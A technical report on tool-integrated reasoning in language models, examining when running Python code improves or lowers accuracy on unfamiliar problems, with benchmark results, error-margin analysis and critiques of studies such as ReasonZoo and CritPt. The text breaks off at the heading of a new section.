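# When running code misleads a language model: tool use on unfamiliar problems

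## How a language model solves a problem by running code

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it adds two long numbers, it predicts the digits much as it predicts words, and it sometimes gets them wrong. These errors accumulate over a long calculation. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculated that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right would get fifty additions all right less than 1% of the time. The usual remedy is a code interpreter, a sandbox closed off from other systems that runs a program the model writes and returns what the program printed. Solving a problem by alternating written reasoning with tool calls, which in this report are mostly runs of Python code, is called tool-integrated reasoning. In text-only reasoning, the same model solves the same problem without a tool.

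The interpreter usually helps on familiar mathematics and programming tests, often by a lot, but on some unusual problems the same models answer worse with it than without it. How the work is divided between the interpreter and the model helps explain how this can happen.

### The loop

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, write the process as two moves that repeat. First the model produces a step:

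$$s_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c_{i-1})$$

Once the code in that step has run, the context grows:

$$c_i = c_{i-1} \oplus s_i \oplus R(s_i)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c_{i-1}$ is the context, meaning everything the model has written and the interpreter has returned so far. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its learned weights. It samples its next step $s_i$, which contains some reasoning and a piece of code, from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same question can take different steps. $R(s_i)$ is the result of running that code, and $\oplus$ means "append", so the new context is the old one followed by the step and its result. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of more code.

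Note that $R$ takes only $s_i$. The interpreter never receives $q$, so it has no way to check the program against the question.

A short problem from Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, shows the loop at work. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? The model first has to settle what each number does: sales reduce the stock and returns increase it. This step, deciding which quantities, rules and question the program should represent, is the formulation. The model then writes it as code:

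```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
```

The interpreter runs the program and returns $R(s_1) = 74$. The context $c_1$ now holds the reasoning, the code and this output. In its next step, the model reads the output and, with nothing left to compute, answers 74.

Gao and colleagues used this problem to show text-only reasoning going wrong. The model computed 200 − 132 − 6 and answered 62. This is a weak example of why a model needs an interpreter, because the arithmetic is correct. The model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. If it had written the same subtraction into a program, the interpreter would have printed 62 without raising an error.

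### Three ways to set it up

Experiments on tool use mostly compare three versions of the loop.

In Program of Thoughts, the method of Chen and colleagues, the loop runs once. The model writes one program, and the program's output is the answer. The prompt contains either a few worked examples or just an instruction, and it steers the model towards small steps and meaningful variable names. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when the variables were named a, b and c, and to 45.8% when the model had to write a single equation. The interpreter can do the arithmetic equally well in all three cases, so accuracy must have fallen because the model wrote worse programs.

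Multi-turn tool use lets the model call the interpreter several times and reason about each result. Zhao and colleagues implement it through function calling, the built-in ability of many general-purpose models to issue a structured request that outside software carries out. The output goes back into the context, so the model can try again after an error message or an implausible number.

The third set-up has the same back-and-forth, but the model learns it through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct final answer. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, started from base models, which have had no training after the first long pass over text, and let them learn by trial and error when calling the interpreter helps. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, and raised the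 permitted number of calls from two to four during training. Late in training, nearly every response contained code. Because this kind of reward depends only on the final answer, a model that formulates a problem badly but happens to get the right answer is not penalized.

### From prompting trick to standard equipment

The program-aided methods are no longer current. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both posted their work in November 2022 and published it in 2023, and both relied mainly on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The clearest result comes from a variant of GSM8K in which Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Text-only accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while accuracy with programs fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the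 small and the large numbers, so most of the drop in text-only accuracy came from arithmetic errors, which an interpreter avoids.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, came next, followed by reinforcement learning. *ReTool* (2025) put live code execution inside the training loop, and its models began to correct their own faulty code. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (September 2025) described tool-integrated reasoning as "a baseline feature" of advanced agentic models. Developers now offer it as a product. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 among the supported models, which run Python and Bash commands in a sandboxed container. An older version of the page says that Claude first evaluates whether code would help.

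Strong models still gain from running code. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 329 combinatorial problems. For each problem, the model had to construct an object that satisfies a list of constraints or report that none exists. With a Python sandbox that included general-purpose constraint solvers, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet ran without an extended-thinking budget, which probably explains part of its low score without the sandbox. Pati and colleagues interpret the gains as a measure of an additional skill, translating informal constraints into a search a computer can run.

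### Four places where an answer can fail

The bakery problem is small enough to show each kind of failure separately.

| Step | What has to go right | How it can fail | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The quantities, rules and question match the problem | The model counts the returned loaves as a loss | Prints 62 |
| Coding | The program states the formulation | The model types 93 twice and leaves out 39 | Prints 20 |
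| Execution | The stated calculation comes out right | Working in text, the model adds 93 and 39 and gets 122 | Gets 132 every time |
| Reading the output | The answer follows from what the program printed | The program prints 74 and the model answers 62 | Nothing; its work is over |

Only the execution row contains a guarantee, and it is conditional. Gao and colleagues write that the computation is accurate "given the correctly generated program". A crash also counts as an execution error, but it produces an error message that the model can act on. The guarantee is also for machine arithmetic, which rounds. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) reproduces a transcript in which a model asks for the roots of $z^3 + 2z^2 + 2z + 4$. Two of those roots have a real part of exactly zero, but the interpreter printed about $1.67 \times 10^{-16}$, and the model had to recognise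 that as zero.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that Program of Thoughts gave to questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program had the wrong values, in 33% the wrong logic, and in 15% both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. The tally includes no mistakes in arithmetic, which is handled by executing the program. It is often impossible to tell from the program alone whether a wrong value comes from formulation or coding, because a misread number and a mistyped one look the same.

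*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a related fault in models that mix prose and code. The model works out an intermediate value in prose, gets it wrong, and copies it into the next program as a constant. The interpreter cannot detect the error, so it computes with the wrong value.

Code that runs without error is some evidence that a language model's answer is correct, but not much. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses by their own model to competition problems from 2024 and 2025. All the code ran without error in 60.6% of the 345 correct responses and 36.0% of the 615 incorrect ones. About half of the responses with error-free code were therefore correct, compared with 36% of all responses. Code failed at some point in the other 39.4% of correct responses. Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages prompt the model to revise, but that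 it can stop reasoning too early when misconceived code runs without error.

A language model can get the correct result from a program and still give a different final answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) include a question that asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning. They tested four open models on four datasets, and such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination. Those models are modest, and the finding may not carry over to the largest ones. An earlier paper, *Program of Thoughts* by Chen and colleagues, contains a milder version of the problem. In one question, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM. The program prints 2.05, which still has to be converted to 1:03 PM and could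 be misread as 1:05.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers call a problem or a tool out-of-distribution when it is unlike those a model trained on. The problem may be unusual while the tool is ordinary Python, as with a puzzle whose rules somebody has just invented. This mainly makes the problem harder to formulate. Or the problem may be as simple as the bakery sum, but the model has to solve it using functions with strange names or a programming language it has rarely seen. The main difficulty then is writing the code and reading the output, and a model that formulates the problem well may still fail at those steps. The problem and the tool can also both be unusual.

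Developers of closed models keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a particular problem. Pati and colleagues note that contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, gets harder to rule out as models are trained on more of the open web. Releasing training problems only partly resolves this. Bai and colleagues released their 38,000 training problems, but they started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a far larger body of text and code.

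That leaves indirect signs, none of them strong. A problem may be newer than the model, or a generator may have produced it for the test. Accuracy may drop when only the surface of a question changes; Pati and colleagues cite earlier work in which new wording and numbers for GSM8K problems moved scores by tens of points. The individual instances in *MathConstraint* are new, but many of the problem families they come from, such as Latin squares, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard, are in textbooks. People also mistake difficulty for novelty. Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% on the easier release of that benchmark and 66.9% on the harder one, which was made largely by increasing the size parameters. That drop shows that the problems got harder, but it gives little evidence about whether they were unfamiliar.

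### The token-budget argument, and what it takes for granted

There is also a theoretical case for tools, which Lin and Xu make in two parts. The first part is about what a model can produce at all. Suppose the answer depends on a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an unpredictable string of $m$ bits for each new input. A model that can call the function gets the string, while a text-only model has to guess it and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. For large $m$, the text-only model therefore has practically no chance of producing some solutions that a model with the tool can produce easily.

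Most mathematics is not like that, since a text-only model could in principle carry out the steps in writing. The second part of the argument is about what this costs. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the checks takes a number of tokens proportional to ten million, far more than a model's context can hold. Lin and Xu treat all solutions that use the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible for a model $M$ on a problem $x$, under a token budget $B$, if it includes at least one solution $y'$ with

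$$M(y' \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{cost}(y') \le B$$

where the cost counts the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. Their theorem is that, once problems of an algorithmic kind are large enough for the budget, the strategies feasible in text form a strict subset of those feasible with a tool. The proof is short. A model with a tool can always leave it alone, so it loses nothing. And the cost of working in text grows with the size of the problem until it exceeds $B$, while the program stays about the same length.

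In one of their example transcripts, a model is asked for how many pairs $(m, n)$, each up to 100, a polygon with $m$ sides of one length and $n$ of another fits in a certain circle. The model reduces the geometry to one equation with no obvious exact solution, then runs a program to check whether the equation has a root for each of the 10,000 pairs. Checking them all in prose would be impractical, but the program was useful only because the model had first found the right equation.

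The theorem ignores the difficulty of formulating the problem as a program. It requires only that $M(y' \mid x) > 0$, so a correct program counts as feasible even if the model would write it once in a billion attempts. This does little harm for a textbook problem, but for an unusual one the chance of a correct formulation is uncertain. Lin and Xu's scale for how well a problem suits computation does allow for this difficulty, since its middle grade is for problems where code works only after a significant insight or "complex problem modeling".

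Their experiments show the same gap between what a model can solve and what it is likely to solve. On 512 competition problems, the model with a tool solved 51.3% at the first attempt, against 35.9% for the text-only model. With 256 attempts at each problem, they solved 82.0% and 68.4% respectively, so the tool widens the range of problems the model can solve. Yet for about three problems in ten, the tool-using model could find a correct solution within 256 attempts, though it would typically fail in a single attempt.

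A model with a tool can always leave it unused, so in principle it loses nothing, but it may use the tool when it shouldn't. On the easier *MathConstraint* release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 82.7% without tools and 71.8% with up to eight rounds of tool calls. Zhao and colleagues also found kinds of problem on which code lowered accuracy. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it compares what the two systems could produce, not what they usually do.

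## Measuring whether code helps on a kind of problem

To find out whether a code interpreter helps with a kind of problem, researchers run the same model on the same problems with and without the interpreter and compare the scores. The difference is a net effect, so it can hide many problems that the model solves in text but gets wrong with code. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems in text and 60 with code. It may have solved the same 50 plus 10 more, or it may have solved 40 new ones and failed 30 that it had solved in text. In the second case, the model would score much higher if it used the interpreter only on problems where it helps.

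### Gains, losses and error margins

Let $G$ be the number of problems a model gets right only with code, $L$ the number it gets right only without code, and $n$ the number of problems in total. The change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{G-L}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{G+L-\frac{(G-L)^2}{n}}$$

A rough 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. With 10 answers gained and none lost, the interval around the 10-point rise is 4 to 16 points. With 40 gained and 30 lost, it is −6 to 26, so the rise could easily be luck. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, leaves out the problems on which the two runs agree. If code made no difference, each remaining problem would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the test calculates the probability that $G+L$ fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly.

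Many papers give only the two accuracies, $a$ and $b$. A reader can then treat the two runs as independent:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{n}}$$

This usually makes the interval too wide, because the problems a model finds hard in text tend to be hard with code too.

A language model samples its answers, so its results also vary by chance. If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ in text and $q_i$ with code, the expected number of losses is $\sum_i p_i(1-q_i)$, which isn't zero even when code has no effect. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time will "gain" about 25 answers and "lose" about 25 between two identical runs on 100 problems. To count the losses caused by code, researchers therefore need several runs in each condition, or at least a comparison between two text-only runs.

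### ReasonZoo

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called ReasonZoo (August 2025) to see whether the benefits of code extend beyond mathematics. It has 3,085 problems in nine categories:

- number calculation, such as rotating points in space or converting between bases
- grade-school mathematics from Chinese competitions
- puzzles such as Sudoku
- ciphers and error-correcting codes
- Boolean logic, including digital circuits and newly defined operations
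- everyday logic, meaning computer-generated clue puzzles
- operations research, such as production planning
- physics, mostly high-school and undergraduate mechanics
- formal language, where the model fills in missing symbols in a string that follows a given grammar

They tested four general-purpose reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They also tested two small mathematics models trained to use code, ToRL and CIR. Each cell below gives a general-purpose model's accuracy in per cent with text only, Program of Thoughts and multi-turn tool use, in that order.

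| Category | Problems | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number calculation | 409 | 40.1 / 42.3 / 46.0 | 57.7 / 57.2 / 65.5 | 44.5 / 51.8 / 58.4 | 37.4 / 55.0 / 69.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 100 | 21 / 36 / 23 | 26 / 42 / 22 | 31 / 39 / 42 | 32 / 22 / 40 |
| Puzzles | 607 | 19.4 / 46.4 / 43.3 | 19.9 / 65.2 / 43.7 | 38.1 / 60.7 / 70.4 | 13.6 / 46.4 / 55.4 |
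| Ciphers and codes | 422 | 46.9 / 57.4 / 50.6 | 50.1 / 69.6 / 51.4 | 75.7 / 78.8 / 79.1 | 40.2 / 48.9 / 66.8 |
| Boolean logic | 401 | 73.7 / 59.7 / 66.4 | 75.8 / 58.5 / 77.3 | 54.8 / 69.0 / 71.6 | 73.9 / 49.3 / 77.3 |
| Everyday logic | 505 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 64.8 | 63.6 / 67.1 / 71.9 | 53.3 / 61.2 / 77.6 | 65.5 / 48.3 / 82.4 |
| Operations research | 100 | 34 / 48 / 45 | 39 / 51 / 54 | 45 / 52 / 58 | 42 / 35 / 51 |
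| Physics | 100 | 22 / 15 / 18 | 27 / 11 / 17 | 40 / 23 / 31 | 41 / 9 / 17 |
| Formal language | 441 | 15.6 / 16.5 / 12.1 | 22.9 / 27.5 / 22.7 | 29.8 / 39.6 / 60.2 | 31.8 / 15.3 / 38.4 |
| Average | | 37.6 / 43.0 / 41.0 | 42.4 / 49.9 / 47.3 | 45.8 / 52.8 / 61.0 | 41.9 / 36.6 / 55.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that models with tools "consistently outperform" those without, on both mathematical and non-mathematical tasks. Seven of the eight average scores rose, all except that of DeepSeek-R1 with Program of Thoughts. Puzzle scores rose the most, by 23 to 45 points in every comparison. But scores fell in 21 of the table's 72 comparisons, including all eight in physics, the only category where every score fell.

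The average weights every category equally, so 100 physics problems count as much as 607 puzzles. With multi-turn tool use, DeepSeek-R1's physics score fell from 41% to 17%, but its average still rose by 13.4 points because gains in other categories outweighed the loss.

In an appendix, the same researchers try to explain the losses. They class abstract physics and formal language as out-of-distribution, and suggest that on such problems the unfamiliar back-and-forth with a tool may mislead a model, or the model may fail to turn the problem into a suitable program. Their table only partly supports this. On formal language, Qwen3-235B doubled its score with multi-turn tool use, from 29.8% to 60.2%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 31.8% to 15.3% with Program of Thoughts but rose to 38.4% with multi-turn tool use. The test had 441 problems, so the larger changes are well outside the margin of error.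 Whether code helps on formal-language problems therefore depends on the model and the method.

The label "out-of-distribution" fits the physics problems badly. Zhao and colleagues chose accessible high-school and undergraduate physics to test reasoning more than knowledge, and such mechanics problems are common in textbooks. The tool was ordinary Python. Code also mostly helped on the everyday-logic puzzles, even though they generated those afresh for the benchmark. The other half of the explanation, that the models failed to turn the problems into suitable programs, is more plausible.

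### How much 100 physics problems can show

The approximate formula above gives these 95% intervals for the changes in physics accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Text-only | Change with Program of Thoughts | Change with multi-turn tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | −7 (−18 to +4) | −4 (−15 to +7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | −16 (−27 to −5) | −10 (−21 to +1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 | −17 (−30 to −4) | −9 (−22 to +4) |
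| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 41 | −32 (−43 to −21) | −24 (−36 to −12) |

Four of the eight drops are clear. Three are with Program of Thoughts, for DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen models. With multi-turn tool use, the more current method, only DeepSeek-R1's drop is clear.

Zhao and colleagues don't report gains and losses by category, but their totals put limits on both. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 41 correct answers to 17, so it lost at least 24 and at most 41. Even if it lost all 41 and gained 17 others, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. Qwen3-8B fell from 22 to 18. The strongest evidence for a real drop would be four answers lost and none gained, which gives a p-value of 0.125, so this drop can't be statistically significant. For Qwen3-32B, which fell from 27 to 17, the result of the test depends on how many answers it lost and gained.

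All eight changes are negative, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but less than eight independent experiments would, because all four models answered the same 100 problems and each model's two tool conditions are compared with the same text-only score. The scores in the three categories with 100 problems are all whole numbers, which suggests a single attempt at each problem. A second attempt might have changed any of these figures by a few points.

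### What else changed along with the tool

A clean comparison would change only whether the model has the interpreter, but ReasonZoo also changed the prompt. Under the text-only prompt, the model has to follow the rules and format the answer as specified. Under the Program of Thoughts prompt, it has to answer in plain text first, and then "must use coding" if it can write Python code. The program's output counts as the answer, so a correct plain-text answer gets no credit if the program returns something else. Scoring the plain-text answers too would have shown how often the program replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

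Requiring code probably explains part of the drop. Some of the physics questions ask which of several statements are true, and a program can return "A and D" only if the model has already written that answer into the code. All four models did worse on physics with Program of Thoughts than with multi-turn tool use, where the prompt allows code "if needed". But DeepSeek-R1 still lost 24 points with multi-turn tool use, so the requirement can't explain the whole drop. The multi-turn prompt also gives the model less freedom than "if needed" suggests, because its guidelines encourage the model to verify its reasoning with code and tell it to run code instead of describing what the code would do.

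Formatting is harder to rule out as a cause of wrong answers. Under the multi-turn prompt, the model must put its final answer in double square brackets, but at least one physics question specifies single ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many answers they marked wrong for format alone. In the one physics failure they print, about a ball on a spring, the model chose a false statement, so its answer was wrong regardless of format.

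Some of the gains from code may also be inflated. Using text alone, Qwen3-235B scored 54.8% on Boolean logic, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%. It also trailed the smaller model on everyday logic. Both results are odd for a model almost thirty times the size. Unfinished or badly formatted answers may have lowered its text-only scores, making the gains from code look larger. In one printed example, the text-only model used up its whole token allowance and guessed. But with an allowance of fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the overhead of calling a tool could slightly lower accuracy. The large average gains came with an allowance of 32,000.

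### Tracing a changed answer to the tool

Zhao and colleagues tried to isolate the tool's effect. They took the problems on which the text-only and tool-using versions of a model disagreed, and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judge whether the tool caused each change. For Qwen3-32B, they credit the tool with corrections amounting to 15.93% with Program of Thoughts and 10.43% with multi-turn tool use. For Qwen3-235B, the figures are 18.98% and 20.15%. They describe these percentages variously as shares of the additional correct answers, of the previously wrong answers and of cases, so they can't be converted into counts. They also report that the tool turned "a notable proportion" of correct answers wrong in every model they examined, but they show the sizes only in a chart.

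The judge is a weak point. It is older than the models it assessed and smaller than the largest of them, and the researchers report no check of its verdicts against human readers. Even a careful reader who sees in a transcript that a model used code and then answered wrongly can't tell whether it would have answered correctly on a second attempt without code. A better control would have been to run the text-only model twice and subtract the changes that occur without code.

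The printed transcripts also contain errors. Two transcripts of successes appear to contain parts of each other's text. One is for a problem about decoding a noisy message, and the other is for a problem about numbers on a blackboard, where somebody repeatedly erases the first six numbers and writes their sum at the end. In the decoding transcript, the interpreter returns "Sum of remaining numbers: 5050", which belongs to the blackboard problem. The blackboard transcript opens with a discussion of the decoding problem. This looks like an editing mistake and not something the models did, but it means neither transcript can be used as evidence of how code led to the right answer.

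The paper contains other errors. It gives the rise in an efficiency score from 32.92 to 33.30 as 0.08 instead of 0.38, and it lists identical text-only token counts for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. These errors are a reason to want a replication before relying on the smaller differences, though they don't show that the accuracies in the main table are wrong.

### Environmental calculations in code and in prose

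*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. In code mode, a model writes one Python function, and the function's return value is the answer. In direct mode, the model works in prose and gives each number with its unit. The grader accepts answers within 5% of the reference.

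If the code crashes or the prose contains no readable answer, the model receives the error message or a reminder and can try again, for up to five attempts. A readable but wrong answer is final. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Code | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 97.6 | 95.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 90.8 | 88.1 | +2.7 |
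| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning on | 91.1 | 90.2 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning off | 81.7 | 83.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning on | 88.5 | 85.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning off | 79.4 | 80.3 | −0.9 |

None of these differences is large. When Ran and colleagues compared the original problems with altered versions, using the same models and up to 436 pairs, their 95% intervals ranged from ±1.0 to ±4.2 points. A test of this size can barely detect differences of one to three points. A quarter of GPT-5.5's two-point gain with reasoning on may also come from the length limit, because seven of its 1,308 direct-mode responses hit that limit before reaching an answer.

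Code mode here resembles Program of Thoughts, the method that lowered scores most in ReasonZoo, yet it lowered these models' scores by at most 1.4 points. This may be because the models are newer. The problems also suit code unusually well. Ran and colleagues kept only problems with a definite numerical answer that a reference program could compute, and they required programs written by models from three developers to agree on that answer. GPT-5.5 was one of those three models, so the selection favours problems it can solve in code. ReasonZoo's physics questions were not filtered this way.

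The averages hide gains and losses on individual problems. In one problem, a model has to find the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet, which has a minus sign because vapour moves towards drier air. Models kept the minus sign in 14 of 18 runs in code mode and 6 of 18 in direct mode. In direct mode, they tended to write the correct law and then report only the magnitude. Another problem asks for the diameters of charged particles, which appear on both sides of the equation, so the model has to find them by repeated approximation. Several direct-mode responses stopped after one round. Still, five of the six model configurations solved this problem in a majority of direct-mode runs, and only four did so in code mode, even though the problem seems ideal for code.

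The repeated runs also show how often answers change under identical conditions. In code mode with reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 91.5% of the problems in at least one of three runs, but only 69.5% in all three, so it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 22% of them. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, the figure was about 5%. Comparing a single run with code to a single run without, as ReasonZoo seems to have done, would wrongly attribute many of these changes to the tool.

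Ran and colleagues found a much larger effect from changing the answer format. On 670 questions from another benchmark, models scored higher when they could pick from four options than when they had to compute the answer in code. The gap was 20 to 39 points after a correction for guessing, even with a lenient 20% tolerance for the computed answers. It was still 12 to 27 points after they removed questions with faulty answer keys. When a model's own result was far off, it often picked the nearest option. Code and prose were nearly tied on the 436 problems, so most of this gap probably comes from the options rather than the coding. The format effect is comparable in size to the physics losses in ReasonZoo, which makes the lack of a format check there more serious.

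Textbook calculations are mostly familiar to models, so Ran and colleagues altered one condition in each of 67 problems to make the standard method invalid, for example by pushing an approximation outside its valid range. When a model had solved the original problem with code, it failed the altered version 3% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. In many of these failures, it returned exactly the number the standard method would give. Ran and colleagues did not report direct-mode results for the altered problems, so it is unclear whether writing code makes a model more likely to fall back on a standard method.

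### Research physics

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on physics much less familiar than ReasonZoo's. More than 50 physicists wrote unpublished research problems for the CritPt benchmark, at about the level of a graduate student's first project. Code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on these problems, although it had lowered every physics score in ReasonZoo. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the 70 test challenges without tools, 10.6% with a code interpreter, and 12.6% with the interpreter and web search.

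These percentages are based on small counts. Each model had five attempts at each challenge, so the scores correspond to 20, 37 and 44 correct answers out of 350. Attempts at the same challenge aren't independent. The 95% interval for the gain would be about 0 to 10 points if the 17 extra correct answers with code came from three or four challenges that GPT-5 had always failed without tools, and much narrower if they were spread over many challenges. If solving a challenge requires at least four correct answers in five attempts, GPT-5 solved three without tools and six with code. On the 187 smaller tasks into which Zhu and colleagues divided the challenges, accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, which makes a real gain more likely.

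The one challenge with a published solution, determining how reliably a small quantum circuit detects its own errors, suggests where such gains come from. GPT-5 solved it in none of five attempts without tools, four of five with code, and two of five with code and web search. According to the description of Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), a system of cooperating AI agents for physics research, the work involves going through about a million combinations of errors and sorting them by their effects. This is tedious to do in prose, but a program can do it easily in a loop once the model has set up the circuit correctly. ReasonZoo's mechanics problems seldom need that much computation, so a program can help less there, and the model may still formulate the problem incorrectly.

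Scores on CritPt have risen a good deal since GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CritPt results from the public leaderboard run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on that leaderboard in September 2026 and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better.

That figure probably understates what the models can do. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit 56 of the 70 challenges and write their own solutions, because the official ones are private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those solutions on the original questions, and 87.5% after the physicists repaired faulty questions and dropped two. The choice of challenges can't fully explain the gap between the earlier figure and 82.6%, since the model would still have scored 66%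 overall if it had failed all 14 unaudited challenges. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the evaluation procedure. On another physics benchmark, they found that the automatic grader had rejected $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$ because the answer key had the equivalent $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$.

Grading problems of this kind could also affect the comparison between runs with and without code. CritPt requires machine-checkable answers, sometimes as a Python function. A model with an interpreter can test such a function before submitting it, so part of GPT-5's gain may come from cleaner answers rather than better physics. Regrading its 2025 responses by hand would settle this.

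Newer agents with code do very well on research-level calculations. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics, most of which would take a specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them with scripts and web search, and 92% without internet access. They varied internet access but not code, so the result doesn't show how many problems the agent would have solved without code. But it makes it hard to argue that physics is unsuited to tool use, despite the trouble the 2025 models had with ReasonZoo's mechanics problems.

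## Choosing between code and written reasoning

If code helps on some problems and hurts on others, somebody has to choose. A user can choose for a whole batch of problems, by switching the interpreter off or by telling the model to use it. Otherwise the model chooses afresh for each problem. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write down when a tool call is worth making:

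$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid x, \text{text}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{text}})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $R$ is the value of a correct answer, the two $C$s measure resources used, such as time or tokens, and $\lambda$ sets how much those resources matter. If $\lambda$ is zero, so is the right-hand side, and the model should use code whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer even slightly, and avoid code that lowers it. Nobody knows the two probabilities for a new problem, so the model or the user has to guess them from what the problem looks like.

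### Features that favour code or text

Code suits problems with many exact steps, a search through many candidates, or a rule that a program can check. Running it also makes it possible to inspect intermediate results, which the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes is hard with text alone. Written reasoning suits problems that depend on a conceptual distinction, are ambiguously worded, or ask for no clear quantity. A model can compare two readings of a problem in prose, but it must give every term one fixed meaning before it can run a program.

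Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer the same problems in text only and in code only, reasoning step by step in both cases. These are some of its success rates, in per cent, on 100 problems per task:

| Task | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 |
| Multiplying numbers | 8 | 100 |
| Working out a date from a description | 88 | 72 |
| Planning how to restack blocks | 52 | 32 |
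| Planning for a team of robots (BoxNet) | 30 | 1 |

The first three rows fit the rule of thumb, but the last two don't. Both planning tasks have exact rules and need search, so a correct program would solve them. GPT-4o often failed to write one. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, explain that such a program has to check constraints, optimise and simulate the moves, and that models seldom got every part right. (Yongchao Chen led both of these papers. The Program of Thoughts paper is by a different Chen.)

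A few examples in the prompt can change whether code or written reasoning works better. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, gave four models optional access to a code interpreter. One task was Countdown, where the model combines the numbers 1 to 10 with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Average accuracy fell from 39.7% in text to 31.3% with the interpreter, even though the task seems ideal for code. It rose to 89.5% when the prompt included two worked solutions that the model itself had produced on practice problems. Some of that gain came from the examples alone. DeepSeek V3 went from 22.1% to 50.5% with examples of written reasoning and no code, and reached 71.6% with examples and code together.

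A model can also combine code and written reasoning. One of the tasks asks for a passage that meets exact constraints, such as four sentences ending in given words. In one printed solution, the model drafts the passage itself and uses code only to check it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.0 Flash, after seeing examples, did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic-grid puzzles, 20% on competition mathematics and 10% on a word-association task.

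### Running a program or only thinking in code

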